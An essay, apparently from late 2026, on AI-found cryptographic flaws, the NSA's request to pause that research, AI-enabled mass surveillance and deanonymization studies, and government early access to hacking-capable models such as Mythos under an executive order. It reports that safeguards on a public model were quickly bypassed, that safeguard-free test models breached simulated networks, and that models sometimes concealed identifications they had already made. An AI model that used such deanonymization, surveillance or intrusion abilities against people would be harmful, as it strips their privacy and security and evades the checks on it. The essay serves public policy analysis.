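AI has made the NSA's old problem urgent again. In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack on HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a file and that nobody has altered it. The attack effectively halves HAWK's key strength. Each extra bit of key strength doubles an attacker's work, so losing half the bits makes an attack far easier. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. The model also found a new attack on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Anthropic published both results in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) because neither affected any system in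 use. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day.

HAWK belonged to post-quantum cryptography, a family of methods that rely on different mathematics from RSA and elliptic-curve encryption. Those older methods still protect much of the internet, but quantum computers will break them if engineers can build the machines large enough. Anthropic published four more papers on 30 November, including one describing a theoretical quantum attack on the type of mathematics behind two post-quantum standards. For the key sizes people use, this attack is much slower than attacks researchers already knew about.

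Anthropic had shown drafts of those papers to outside cryptographers and the US government, according to a company statement quoted in thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*. More than 20 cryptographers reviewed the findings and advised everyone to keep moving to the new standards.

Other findings remained secret. On 2 December, WSVN reports, the NSA announced that leading AI companies had told it about "recent discoveries that impact the security" of some encryption systems. It told operators of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum methods. But the same day, the NSA and two other agencies said that recent advances did not yet pose an immediate and widespread threat. According to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, a US official said the warning was not about Anthropic's published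 papers.

Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the warning late that night. Matthew Prince, who heads the internet company Cloudflare, wrote: "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it's a big deal." He told one person to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was vulnerable, as quoted in The Straits Times' *'Do not ignore this'*.

On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography protecting the internet. In the joint statement published by Anthropic (2026), the companies said they had promptly told the government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They are restricting access to the findings and withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They also plan to move their own systems to post-quantum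 encryption by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

*OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the discovery new and valid. The NSA had briefed the centre, which is part of GCHQ, a close NSA partner, so his confirmation does not come from an outsider. The two AI companies have not named the affected algorithms. The *Financial Times* reported that the findings did not compromise RSA-2048, a common form of RSA, while Google and Mozilla announced on 3 December that they would stop using a popular elliptic curve called P-256. It is therefore a plausible guess that the flaws affect elliptic curves.

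### The reported request to pause

On 3 December the *New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team coordinating closely with the agency, according to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. This account comes from journalists with unnamed sources, and the public statements do not mention any request to stop research.

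Three days later, Axios published *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). It reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the government since the summer about unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause, partly because intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work. VandeHei could not establish whether all of them paused. He also reported that the NSA quietly reviews unreleased models, and he thought the agency's approach sensible.

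Two reports make the request more believable, although they may share sources. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, had also told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems that might break cryptography, according to The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math*. Faisal dates Chen's instruction to mid-November, which fits the *New York Times* account. But OpenAI had its own reasons for caution, and nobody has shown that Chen was passing on a government request.

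It is also unclear whether the companies are still doing the research. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) treats their joint statement as apparent confirmation that they are, because in it the companies, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, warned that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries. They defended testing in general, but also said they were adding safeguards to stop their models, including internal ones, from helping to develop new attacks. They could have said all of this even if they had paused some of the work.

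### How 2026 differs from 1980

| | Around 1980 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the knowledge | The NSA, and academics in several countries | At least two AI companies, the NSA and those they have briefed |
| What is voluntary | Sending in papers and accepting changes; secrecy orders were compulsory | By the companies' account, reporting and consultation; the terms of any pause are unknown |
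| What the public is told | The review scheme's terms, and Davida's objections | That weaknesses exist and what to install, but not the methods or dates |
| Who benefits from delay | Mainly the NSA's codebreakers | People replacing old encryption, and any agency that can already exploit it |

The NSA's position is stronger now in one important way. In 1980 it would have needed the cooperation of every capable mathematician and had no way to get it. The relevant work in 2026 depends on unreleased models and a great deal of computing power, so a request to two or three companies can cover much of the field. This advantage may not last. The companies pointed out that American labs are not the only ones, and that a pause slows a Chinese lab only if that lab was relying on stolen American work.

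An AI company might also reasonably find a voluntary request from the intelligence agencies harder to refuse than a professor did. A professor who ignored the NSA's advice in 1981 might have lost a research grant. For an AI company, the government is a customer and possible regulator, and the company has already made it promises. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, said on 5 December that it was critical for the companies to act responsibly, as they had committed to do in an accord with the White House.

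Delaying publication of an attack's details can help the public by giving banks and the makers of browsers and phones time to replace the vulnerable encryption. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports such delays but opposes slowing the research itself, since other countries can make the same discoveries. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she may have a commercial interest in this argument, but the history of the 1981 scheme supports it.

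Delaying the warning is harder to defend. Intelligence agencies in the United States and elsewhere record encrypted messages they hope to read later, as CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* explains. Replacing the encryption in 2027 won't protect a message recorded in September 2026. If Axios is right that the government had known of the companies' progress since the summer, every month before the warning added to the messages at risk. Some of that time may have gone into checking the findings and preparing guidance. Because the companies have withheld the dates, outsiders can't tell how much of the delay was necessary.

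The NSA would also benefit for as long as it knew of a weakness and its targets did not. But its 2 December warning is good evidence that it eventually put defence first, because foreign governments can read the warning and upgrade too. It handled EternalBlue very differently, keeping that Windows exploit secret for more than five years. However, neither the NSA nor the companies said in their statements whether the government's board for reviewing software flaws had considered the findings, so other departments may have had no say in the timing.

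Dual_EC_DRBG has made some cryptographers wary of any encryption the NSA recommends. The post-quantum standards are easier to trust, because NIST chose them through an open international competition and many independent researchers have tried to break them. The cryptographers who reviewed Anthropic's November papers still recommend hybrids, which combine methods based on different mathematics. If one method has a weakness, whether accidental or planted, a well-designed hybrid remains secure as long as the other method holds.

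## How AI removes the labour limit on surveillance

Even when an agency gets past a target's encryption, someone has to make sense of the messages. That used to take a lot of people, such as NSA analysts reading telegrams or Stasi officers reading informants' reports. Recording communications has since become much easier than reading or listening to them. Under its SOMALGET programme, the NSA recorded nearly every mobile phone call in the Bahamas and kept the recordings for 30 days, according to Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*. NSA staff could have listened to only a tiny fraction of them.

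Schneier uses "surveillance" narrowly to mean tracking what people do. This became cheap years ago because phones, bank cards and websites record movements and purchases automatically. Spying on what people say remained expensive. Software could search for keywords, but people who knew which words a government was looking for could use others.

A language model can follow a conversation even when the speakers avoid the obvious words, and an agency can run as many copies of the model as it can pay for. Schneier imagines an official asking who has discussed a topic in the past month, or whether anyone told a suspect to do what he did. The official could also map a secret organisation by asking who gives similar instructions to several people, and then who those people pass the instructions on to.

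### What it costs to follow someone, and to read everyone

Bankston and Soltani (2014), in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, estimated what American police paid to track one person's location. A covert team needed about five cars to cover every direction the target might turn. With one agent per car at $50 an hour, plus running costs, the team cost $275 an hour. A GPS tracker required two agents for two hours, to attach it and later remove it, and a monthly fee of about $40. Following a car for 28 days cost $240 with a tracker, compared with $184,800 with a covert team.

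| Method (2014 estimates) | Cost per hour over one day | Cost per hour over 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| Five-car team | $275 | $275 |
| One car following a radio beeper | $113 | $105 |
| GPS tracker | $10 | $0.36 |
| Phone location from AT&T | $5.21 | $1.19 |
| Phone location from Sprint | $1.25 | $0.04 |

The estimates were a response to a 2012 Supreme Court case about a GPS tracker, in which Justice Samuel Alito wrote that before computers "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Bankston and Soltani proposed that when a new method cuts the cost to a tenth or less, courts should treat its use as a search under the Fourth Amendment. The Court has not adopted that rule, but in 2018 it required a warrant for a week of someone's phone location records, partly because such tracking had become cheap.

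Bankston and Soltani counted only the cost of getting the locations, not of reviewing them afterwards. Reviewing is the part that AI makes cheaper.

As a hypothetical example, suppose 340 million people, roughly the population of the United States, each produce 15,000 words a day in speech and writing. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000 words, which is what eight people produce in a day. Reading everything would take about 42 million full-time readers, around a quarter of the American workforce. At $50 an hour, they would cost $17 billion a day.

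AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. Each person's 15,000 words come to about 20,000 tokens, so the whole population produces 6.8 trillion tokens a day. At $0.10 per million, a model could read a day's worth for $680,000.

Google used to charge that price for one of its cheapest models, but the successor costs $0.25, according to The Decoder's *Google's fastest and cheapest model Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite got smarter*. The Chinese company DeepSeek now charges $0.15 per million tokens read and $0.60 per million written for its V4.1 Flash model, and double at busy times, according to Yotta Labs (2026). At the normal rates, reading everything would cost about $1.02 million a day, and writing a 150-word summary of each person's day would add about $41,000. An American agency would not send intercepted messages to DeepSeek, but it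 could download the model and run it on its own computers, which might cost more or less.

The best models cost far more. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol judge whether each of thousands of documents was written by a person or AI, and explain why. This cost $27 per 1,000 documents, which averaged 751 words. At that rate the illustration would cost about $180 million a day, or $67 billion a year. An agency would more likely use a cheap model to discard nearly everything and an expensive one to examine the rest, so nobody would see what the cheap model wrongly discarded.

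The sum also leaves out collection, which is probably the hardest part. Microphones don't pick up most of what people say, and encryption protects much of what they write. Storage, transcription and translation cost money too.

The agency might also want employees to check the model's results. If the model flagged one person in a thousand each day, and an employee spent ten minutes on each, the agency would need about 7,000 full-time checkers. At $50 an hour, they would cost $2.8 million a day, well over twice as much as the model. So an agency that wants to be accurate still needs labour, but AI lets one that cares less about accuracy do without most of it.

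### Where the data comes from

Section 702 interception starts with chosen foreign targets, but Executive Order 12333, a presidential order on intelligence, allows bulk collection abroad without court supervision. Just Security argues that collection under the order almost certainly brings in far more data than Section 702. Inside the United States, cameras record number plates and faces, and police can copy the contents of phones they seize.

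Agencies also buy data, including the locations that phone apps collect from their users and brokers resell. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden in 2021 that it did not think the Supreme Court's 2018 ruling required a warrant for location data it had bought. In a letter published in January 2024, the NSA acknowledged buying records of internet connections, including some between computers inside the United States, though not the content of messages.

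Scott (2026) argues that government purchases of commercial data undermine the 2015 law that ended bulk collection of phone records. He works for EPIC, a privacy group that campaigns to ban such purchases. He cites a *New York Times* report that the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's AI to analyse commercial data on Americans in bulk, including their locations and web browsing. In 2024 the House voted 219 to 199 to stop agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant to get (Guariglia, 2026), but the bill did not become law.

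The US government already holds a lot of information in separate places, such as tax, benefit and immigration records. In March 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to share more of it with one another. The following month the tax agency agreed to give addresses to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). ICE asked about roughly 1.28 million people, but the tax agency could match only about 47,000 of them to its records. The low match rate suggests that combining databases doesn't automatically give a government a clear picture of everyone. A federal judge blocked further sharing that November.

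### Putting names to anonymous writing

Before an agency can combine what it knows about someone, it has to work out which records belong to that person. This is easy when the records share a phone number, but it used to be hard when they came from an anonymous account. In 2026, several teams tested how well language models can identify records that belong to the same person.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers from a summary of each user's posts, then asked an AI agent with web search to identify the user. The agent named 226 correctly (67 percent) and 25 wrongly, and mostly declined to guess about the others. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

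They also built a cheaper method for large databases. One model extracts facts from each person's posts, such as their city or profession. Software then finds the accounts with the most similar facts, and stronger models compare the most likely matches and give each a confidence score. The team used this method to match 987 LinkedIn profiles against about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. With the confidence threshold set so that 99 percent of its answers were right, it found 45 percent of the matches, compared with 0.1 percent for an older statistical technique.

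Lermen and colleagues warn that their success rates may be too high for ordinary anonymous accounts, because people who link to their own LinkedIn page are probably less careful than people who want to hide. They expect their rate of wrong answers to be a better estimate for those accounts.

By November, a model could often identify a text's author without web search. Desai and colleagues gave models a single text and asked who wrote it, with no list of candidates. One team member had helped run the 2020 ICML machine-learning conference and still had access to its 15,136 anonymous peer reviews, whose authors had never become public. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55 percent of them. It also gave the right username for 31 percent of recent comments on the discussion site Reddit, and for 69 percent of those by people who had posted more than 500 times in the past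 year.

The model's confidence was a good guide to whether it was right. In the tests on recent public writing, it was at least 25 percent confident in about a quarter of its answers, and 87 percent of those were correct. It gave a wrong answer with at least 80 percent confidence only 0.3 percent of the time. An official could act on the high-confidence answers and ignore the rest.

How easily a model can identify a writer depends largely on how much that person has already published. Claude Opus 5.5, an earlier model, correctly identified no one when given 91 stories by writers unfamiliar to it. The ICML reviewers were researchers who publish constantly, so the 55 percent result is weak evidence about a shop assistant with a new account. A prolific journalist or activist is much more exposed, and deleting old posts doesn't remove them from models that companies have already trained.

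Hiding names offers little protection either. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) had a model write 822 realistic interviews from facts about real people, leaving out their names. They then tested whether 15 combinations of models and settings could identify the people. The best five each identified 47 to 48 percent. When Wen and Li also masked other names, such as those of organisations and places, at least one model could still identify the person in 85 percent of a sample of interviews that models had solved before. All the people had public web pages, which made the task easier.

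This matters for the rules on intelligence reports, which usually replace an American's name with a label such as "USP1". An analyst who wants the name must request it, and the agency records the request. Just Security argues that a model could infer the name from the rest of the report, without a request or an obvious record. Nobody has published a test on real intelligence reports, but the experiments make the argument plausible. Telling a model to protect privacy would not be enough. In Wen and Li's tests, such instructions greatly reduced the best models' success, but in 37 percent of the cases where a model withheld the name, it had already identified the person.

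Identifying a critic from their writing also lets officials avoid demanding the name from a company, a step the critic could challenge in court. In January 2026 the Department of Homeland Security withdrew a demand that Meta identify the people behind accounts tracking immigration raids in Pennsylvania, after one of those people challenged it in court.

### Summaries and searches

Once an agency has linked someone's records, a model can turn them into a profile. Guariglia gives the example of a person who often visits a mosque's website, responds to its social media posts, and has a phone that is near the mosque during prayers. Each fact might mean little on its own, but together they suggest the person's religion, and nobody needed probable cause to combine them.

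Rules written for keyword searches also work poorly for models. The rules on searching Section 702 data for Americans apply when someone enters a search term for a particular American, such as an email address. An analyst could instead ask a model who is organising a protest. The model might name an American whose messages never contain the word "protest", although the analyst had not searched for anyone by name.

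AI could also weaken deletion rules. Agencies generally have to delete Americans' communications after five years unless an official decides in writing that they have intelligence value. When people had to review each message, much of the data was deleted unread. Just Security points out that a model could write these justifications in huge numbers, leaving the official to sign whatever it produced.

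In 2005 Richard Posner, then a federal judge, argued that a computer cannot invade anyone's privacy by sifting data, and that this sifting keeps most private messages away from human readers. He was right about the messages a computer discards, but his argument is much weaker if the computer keeps a summary of everybody, because an official can then read about a person's life in a minute.

### Why most of the alarms would be false

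Suppose an agency wants a list of likely terrorists in a population of 300 million that includes 3,000 real plotters. A test that catches 99 percent of plotters and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of everyone else would flag 2,970 plotters and about 300,000 innocent people, or roughly 100 innocent people for each plotter.

The share of alarms that are true is *pT* / (*pT* + (1 − *p*)*F*), where *p* is the share of people who are plotters, *T* is the share of plotters the test catches and *F* is the share of other people it wrongly flags. Here *p* is one in 100,000, so even a tiny *F* makes most alarms false. Spending one working week on each person flagged would occupy more than 5,800 agents for a year.

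A second test could help a lot. If it had the same error rates as the first and made unrelated mistakes, about 2,940 plotters and 300 innocent people would still be flagged, and nine in ten alarms would be correct. But two models reading the same messages would tend to make the same mistakes. Both might flag an innocent novelist researching bombs, for example.

The assumed error rates are also very generous, and an agency would struggle to measure the real ones, because a man who is flagged but never attacks anyone may have been harmless, or something may have stopped him. Identifying an anonymous writer is easier to get right because there is a correct answer, which an investigator can often check. Lermen and colleagues estimated that even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, their method could find at least 9 percent of the matches, with nine out of ten of the matches it proposed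 being correct.

A test that is nearly useless for finding terrorists could be excellent for finding dissidents, because dissent is much more common. Suppose 30 million of the 300 million people criticise the government. With the same error rates, the test would correctly flag 29.7 million critics and wrongly flag 270,000 other people, so 99 percent of its alarms would be correct.

A government that mainly wants to intimidate people may not mind false alarms, because wrongly questioning someone does it little harm and may make the neighbours more careful. Whether such fear keeps a regime in power is a separate question. False alarms are a serious problem for a government where courts require evidence and officials answer for their mistakes.

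### Xinjiang's platform

The best-documented system for ranking a whole population is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which police in Xinjiang have used since about 2016. Human Rights Watch obtained the platform's mobile app and published an analysis of its code in 2019. The app flagged people for officials to investigate if they used an unusual amount of electricity, avoided the front door or seldom socialised with neighbours. It also classed dozens of ordinary internet tools, including WhatsApp, as suspicious.

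A leaked Chinese government bulletin shows that in one week of June 2017, a surveillance platform listed 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as "suspicious". Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", the government's name for its internment camps, and put 706 in criminal detention. China says its policies in Xinjiang were a response to terrorism, and there had been real attacks, including one that killed dozens of people at a market in Ürümqi in 2014. But it is very unlikely that 15,000 people in one part of the region were about to commit violence. So many false alarms would ruin a criminal investigation, but they did not stop the authorities, who did not have to prove anything to an independent court.

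The Xinjiang system did not need a language model. Much of the app seems to have worked by simple rules, and the system used an enormous amount of labour. Xinjiang advertised around 100,000 security jobs in about a year, and officials visited homes to fill in the app's forms. AI could now do more of the sorting and some of the data entry, but a government would still need many people willing to build the camps and make the arrests.

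### What American agencies are doing

In August 2026, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) published a request for information about a system that would use an AI assistant to analyze billions of records (Biometric Update, *ICE seeks AI platform to analyze billions of investigative records*). The records would include live wiretaps, phone locations, bank transactions, browsing histories, social media and the contents of seized phones. An investigator could ask in ordinary English for a timeline or a map of someone's contacts, and at least 500 people could use the system at once.

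ICE says the system is for criminal investigations, not mass surveillance, and the request does not commit the agency to buying anything. ICE also wants the system to log every exchange with the AI so that auditors can trace it. Logging would be a real safeguard, but it would not limit whose records go into the system.

The US government already uses other tools. According to the Department of Homeland Security's inventory of AI systems, ICE has used a language model since May 2025 to summarise and translate tips from the public. The news site 404 Media reported in January 2026 that ICE agents also had a tool, made by the data company Palantir, that shows possible targets on a map, with a file on each and a score for how likely the address is to be right. The same month it reported that Mobile Fortify, a face-recognition app used by immigration agents, had given two different wrong names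 for one detained woman. In March 2025 Axios reported that the State Department would use AI to search foreign students' social media accounts and cancel the visas of those who appeared to support Hamas.

Less is public about the NSA. In September 2026 David Imbordino, who heads its cybersecurity directorate, said the agency was looking at how AI could "triage so much more" of what it collects, according to Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*. "Volume has always been a problem," he said. He expected work that now takes analysts days or weeks to take much less time. ExecutiveBiz's *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* reports that the NSA also planned to start a reorganisation in October that includes a centre devoted to AI. The CIA plans to give its analysts AI "coworkers" that draft text and pick out trends, but it says people will still do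 the thinking.

These are statements of intent, and they mostly concern foreign intelligence, where faster reading could save lives. They don't show that the NSA is using language models on Americans' messages. The surveillance court may have considered the question for Section 702, but if so, its analysis is still secret.

### Do humans check the output?

Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said in August 2026 that using AI will "always require that human to double-, triple-check" the output and make sure the agency is complying with the law (ExecutiveGov, *Tim Kosiba*). If a model suggests leads and an NSA analyst then reads the original messages, the analyst should catch many of the things the model made up or misread.

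It will be hard to keep that up as the volume grows, since the model is meant to handle more than people can read. Guariglia warns that officials short of time may just approve a system's output. Just Security cites research on automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily, and notes that language models sound confident even when their evidence is weak. Analysts are also supposed to trace each claim in a report to its source, which is difficult if a model has summarised thousands of messages in one paragraph.

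Checking the output also can't reveal what the model missed. To find that, an agency would have to have people read a random sample of the discarded messages, and neither Kosiba nor Imbordino mentioned doing so. Nor does a human in the loop protect anyone if that human wants to misuse the system, like the FBI employee who searched for 19,000 political donors.

A shortage of labour has limited oversight as well as surveillance. Justice Department lawyers used to review only a sample of the FBI's searches, and an AI model could help them examine the stated reason for every one. It couldn't do this for searches the FBI doesn't record, and the FBI reportedly used filters on Section 702 data without recording them as searches.

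## Government early access to AI models that can hack

A model that finds software flaws is more useful to whoever gets it first. They can use the same findings to repair their own systems or to break into other people's before the owners know what needs fixing. Early access matters less for a model that summarises intercepted messages, which is just as useful to an agency if other people have it too.

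### What a head start is worth

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests new models, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a hardened simulated company network without human help in every completed run (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). In April, the best result on a much easier network had been three successes in ten attempts, by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

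The December test had limits because the institute switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more internal access at the start than the testers intended. But the attacks were cheap. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost a median of $168.

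Switching off the safeguards makes the test less relevant to criminals using the public version of a model and more relevant to governments. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access* reports that developers frequently give the US government's civilian testers versions with reduced safeguards. A government with early access may therefore get a less restricted model than the public does, and get it sooner.

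The company that builds a model always has it before any government does, and the head start a government gets from early access may be short. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview within weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The British institute thinks that models anyone can download may have abilities like Astra's in 2027, according to Fakti's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*.

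### The NSA and Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, because it considered the model's hacking abilities too dangerous for a wider release. Anthropic named only 12 of the organisations. Two sources told Axios that the NSA was using the model, and one said the agency was among the unnamed organisations with access. The Pentagon, which oversees the NSA, was trying to cut Anthropic off in a dispute over limits on the use of its models. Axios could not establish how the NSA was using Mythos Preview, though most organisations with access were using it to scan their own systems for flaws.

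Later reports suggest that the NSA widened its use of Mythos. *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* (Curry, 2026) reports that the agency began with its own systems, moved on to looking for flaws in Microsoft's, and then explored using the model for attacks. In early June, the *Financial Times* reported that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency, helping staff use and adapt the model. Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* adds that the newspaper's sources expected the model to help break into networks in countries such as China and Iran, but did not know whether the engineers were assisting in live operations. Neither Anthropic nor the NSA has publicly confirmed the arrangement. The NSA's access is fairly well established because several outlets have reported it, but the claim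 about attacks depends mainly on one newspaper's unnamed sources.

In late April the White House rejected Anthropic's plan to give Mythos to roughly 70 more companies. It had security concerns and, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*, also worried that Anthropic might not have enough computing power for so many users, which could limit the government's own access. By 2 June the programme had nevertheless expanded to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

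That month Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 was for approved organisations and had fewer. Within days, Amazon researchers found a way around Fable's safeguards. On 12 June the administration barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either version. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both off for everyone. Companies that used them to find and fix flaws also lost access, and *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) describes frustration across the security industry.

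Parts of the NSA also lost access to Mythos 5, though the agency may have kept earlier versions, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*. The agency's red teams, which attack the government's own networks to find weaknesses, reportedly lost access because their authority to use the model came through Project Glasswing.

Shortly before, Senator Mark Warner, the leading Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, had said that the NSA's director told him Mythos broke into almost all of "our classified systems" within hours. A US official then told a journalist at *The Economist* that Warner had misunderstood an account of a red-team exercise. The public cannot tell who was right. If the official was right, even a senator who receives classified briefings misunderstood what the NSA was doing with the model.

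On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed more than 100 American institutions to use Mythos 5. The same day OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted most of the remaining restrictions around the start of July, after Anthropic added safeguards and offered the government expanded early access to future models, according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models*.

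### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June, ten days before the ban, President Trump signed an order on early access. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave officials 60 days to set up a procedure for models with advanced hacking abilities.

Officials had to create a classified benchmark to measure how well a model can hack, and choose the threshold a model must pass to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model is covered. The director first consults others, including the National Cyber Director and the head of CISA, the agency that helps protect civilian networks, but the order gives them no vote. Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may not learn exactly why its model was or wasn't covered.

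Developers can ask whether a model they are still building is covered. If it is, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners". The public may wait much longer than those partners. The order doesn't require the government to give up the model when the 30 days end.

The government and the developer choose the trusted partners together. The order does not define "trusted partners", but the stated aims are to promote "secure innovation" and protect critical infrastructure such as power and water systems. Another part of the order directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Without this help, these institutions would probably be among the last to get the tools.

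Helping to choose who gets early access also gives the government some power over companies that never deal with the NSA. A bank on the list can check its systems before a rival that is not on it. Foreign governments face the same problem. Semafor reports that European officials and other allies were frustrated in June at having to depend on decisions in Washington.

The final clause of the section on covered models bars officials from reading the section as authority to require a licence or permit for releasing a model. The clause does not stop them from using another law, and on 12 June they used export controls to require Anthropic to get a licence before letting foreigners use its newest models.

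Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, considers the legal basis for the export controls unsettled. Such controls regulate goods, software and technical information that cross a border, but a model like Mythos stays on American computers while foreigners use it over the internet. The controls still took Anthropic's newest models offline for at least about two weeks. Developers that saw this have a reason to take part in a voluntary review, so the scheme is less voluntary than it looks on paper.

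### "Access to all the models"

On 5 June Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which orders defence and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff "without delay". The agencies must also buy from several suppliers and ensure that no company can switch off a system they depend on. Later that month, however, NSA analysts lost access to Mythos 5 because of the administration's own export controls.

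The directive replaced a Biden-era memorandum, and Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift from cautious governance to fast adoption. The directive bars agencies from using AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", which still leaves them free to use it for any surveillance that existing law allows. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC accuses the directive of paying "lip service" to civil liberties. The directive also called for a classified annex within 90 days, so the public cannot read the whole policy.

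Under the same directive, the NSA and other agencies offer to help AI companies protect their models from theft. They can share intelligence about threats, help vet employees and join practice attacks on the companies' systems. This could prevent a hostile state from stealing a model that can hack. It also gives the NSA a closer view of the companies whose models it assesses.

In August Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said the agency was talking to developers because it wanted "access to all the models" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). He did not confirm whether any company had given the agency an unreleased model. According to ExecutiveGov, access could mean using a service run by the company or running the model on government computers. The second would make it much harder for the company to see what the agency was doing.

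Earlier in August, the White House told developers that the testing programme would exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. This leaves a large gap, because once such a model is public, nobody can restrict it to trusted partners or take it back. In 2025, open-weight models were six to ten months behind the leading models in hacking tests by Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute found that this lag had shortened by early 2026, but it could not predict whether open-weight models would match the jump that came with Mythos Preview.

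### One flaw over 30 days

Suppose a developer gives the NSA a covered model on day 0 and plans to release it to trusted partners on day 30. On day 2 the model finds an unknown flaw in an email program that hospitals, companies and foreign ministries all use. The email program's maker needs 18 days to prepare a fix, and the NSA needs three days to write an exploit. Once the partners have the model, one of them scans the same program and finds the flaw in two days.

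| Day | If the NSA reports the flaw | If the NSA keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The NSA tells the maker | The NSA tells nobody outside the government |
| 5 | The maker is working on a fix | The NSA can break into any server running the program |
| 20 | The maker releases the fix | The maker still doesn't know |
| 30 | Partners get the model; many users have the fix | Partners get the model; nobody has the fix |
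| 32 | A partner's scan finds only copies that still need the fix | A partner finds the flaw and tells the maker |
| 50 | Slower users have had 30 days to install the fix | The maker releases the fix |

Keeping the flaw secret delays the fix by 30 days, the length of the government's head start. The NSA can use its exploit for 45 days, from day 5 to day 50, and for longer against anyone slow to install the fix. The fix does not remove an intruder who is already inside, so if the NSA got into a foreign ministry during those 45 days, it might go on reading the ministry's email for years. The hospitals go without a fix for the extra 30 days, and a criminal or another state could find the same flaw in that time.

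The delay would be longer if no trusted partner looked at that program. The choice of partners therefore affects how long a secret flaw lasts, and the government helps make that choice.

Reporting the flaw has drawbacks too. The NSA loses a way into the foreign ministry, and the fix alerts attackers to the flaw. The NSA could also do both, reporting the flaw on day 2 and using it from day 5 until the fix comes out on day 20. An official count would still include the flaw as disclosed.

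### What the order leaves to secret procedure

Parts of the order favour fixing flaws. It sets up a Treasury-led clearinghouse, in which the NSA takes part, to confirm flaws and coordinate fixes. The stated purpose of choosing trusted partners is mostly defensive. Access also comes with "use" and "nondisclosure" requirements, so a developer could ask the NSA to agree to use an unreleased model only for testing.

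But the order doesn't bar the government from using a covered model for attacks during the 30 days, or require it to report the flaws the model finds. The order's section on hacking with AI deals with criminals. The existing equities process, which the order doesn't mention, would presumably decide whether to report a flaw or keep it secret.

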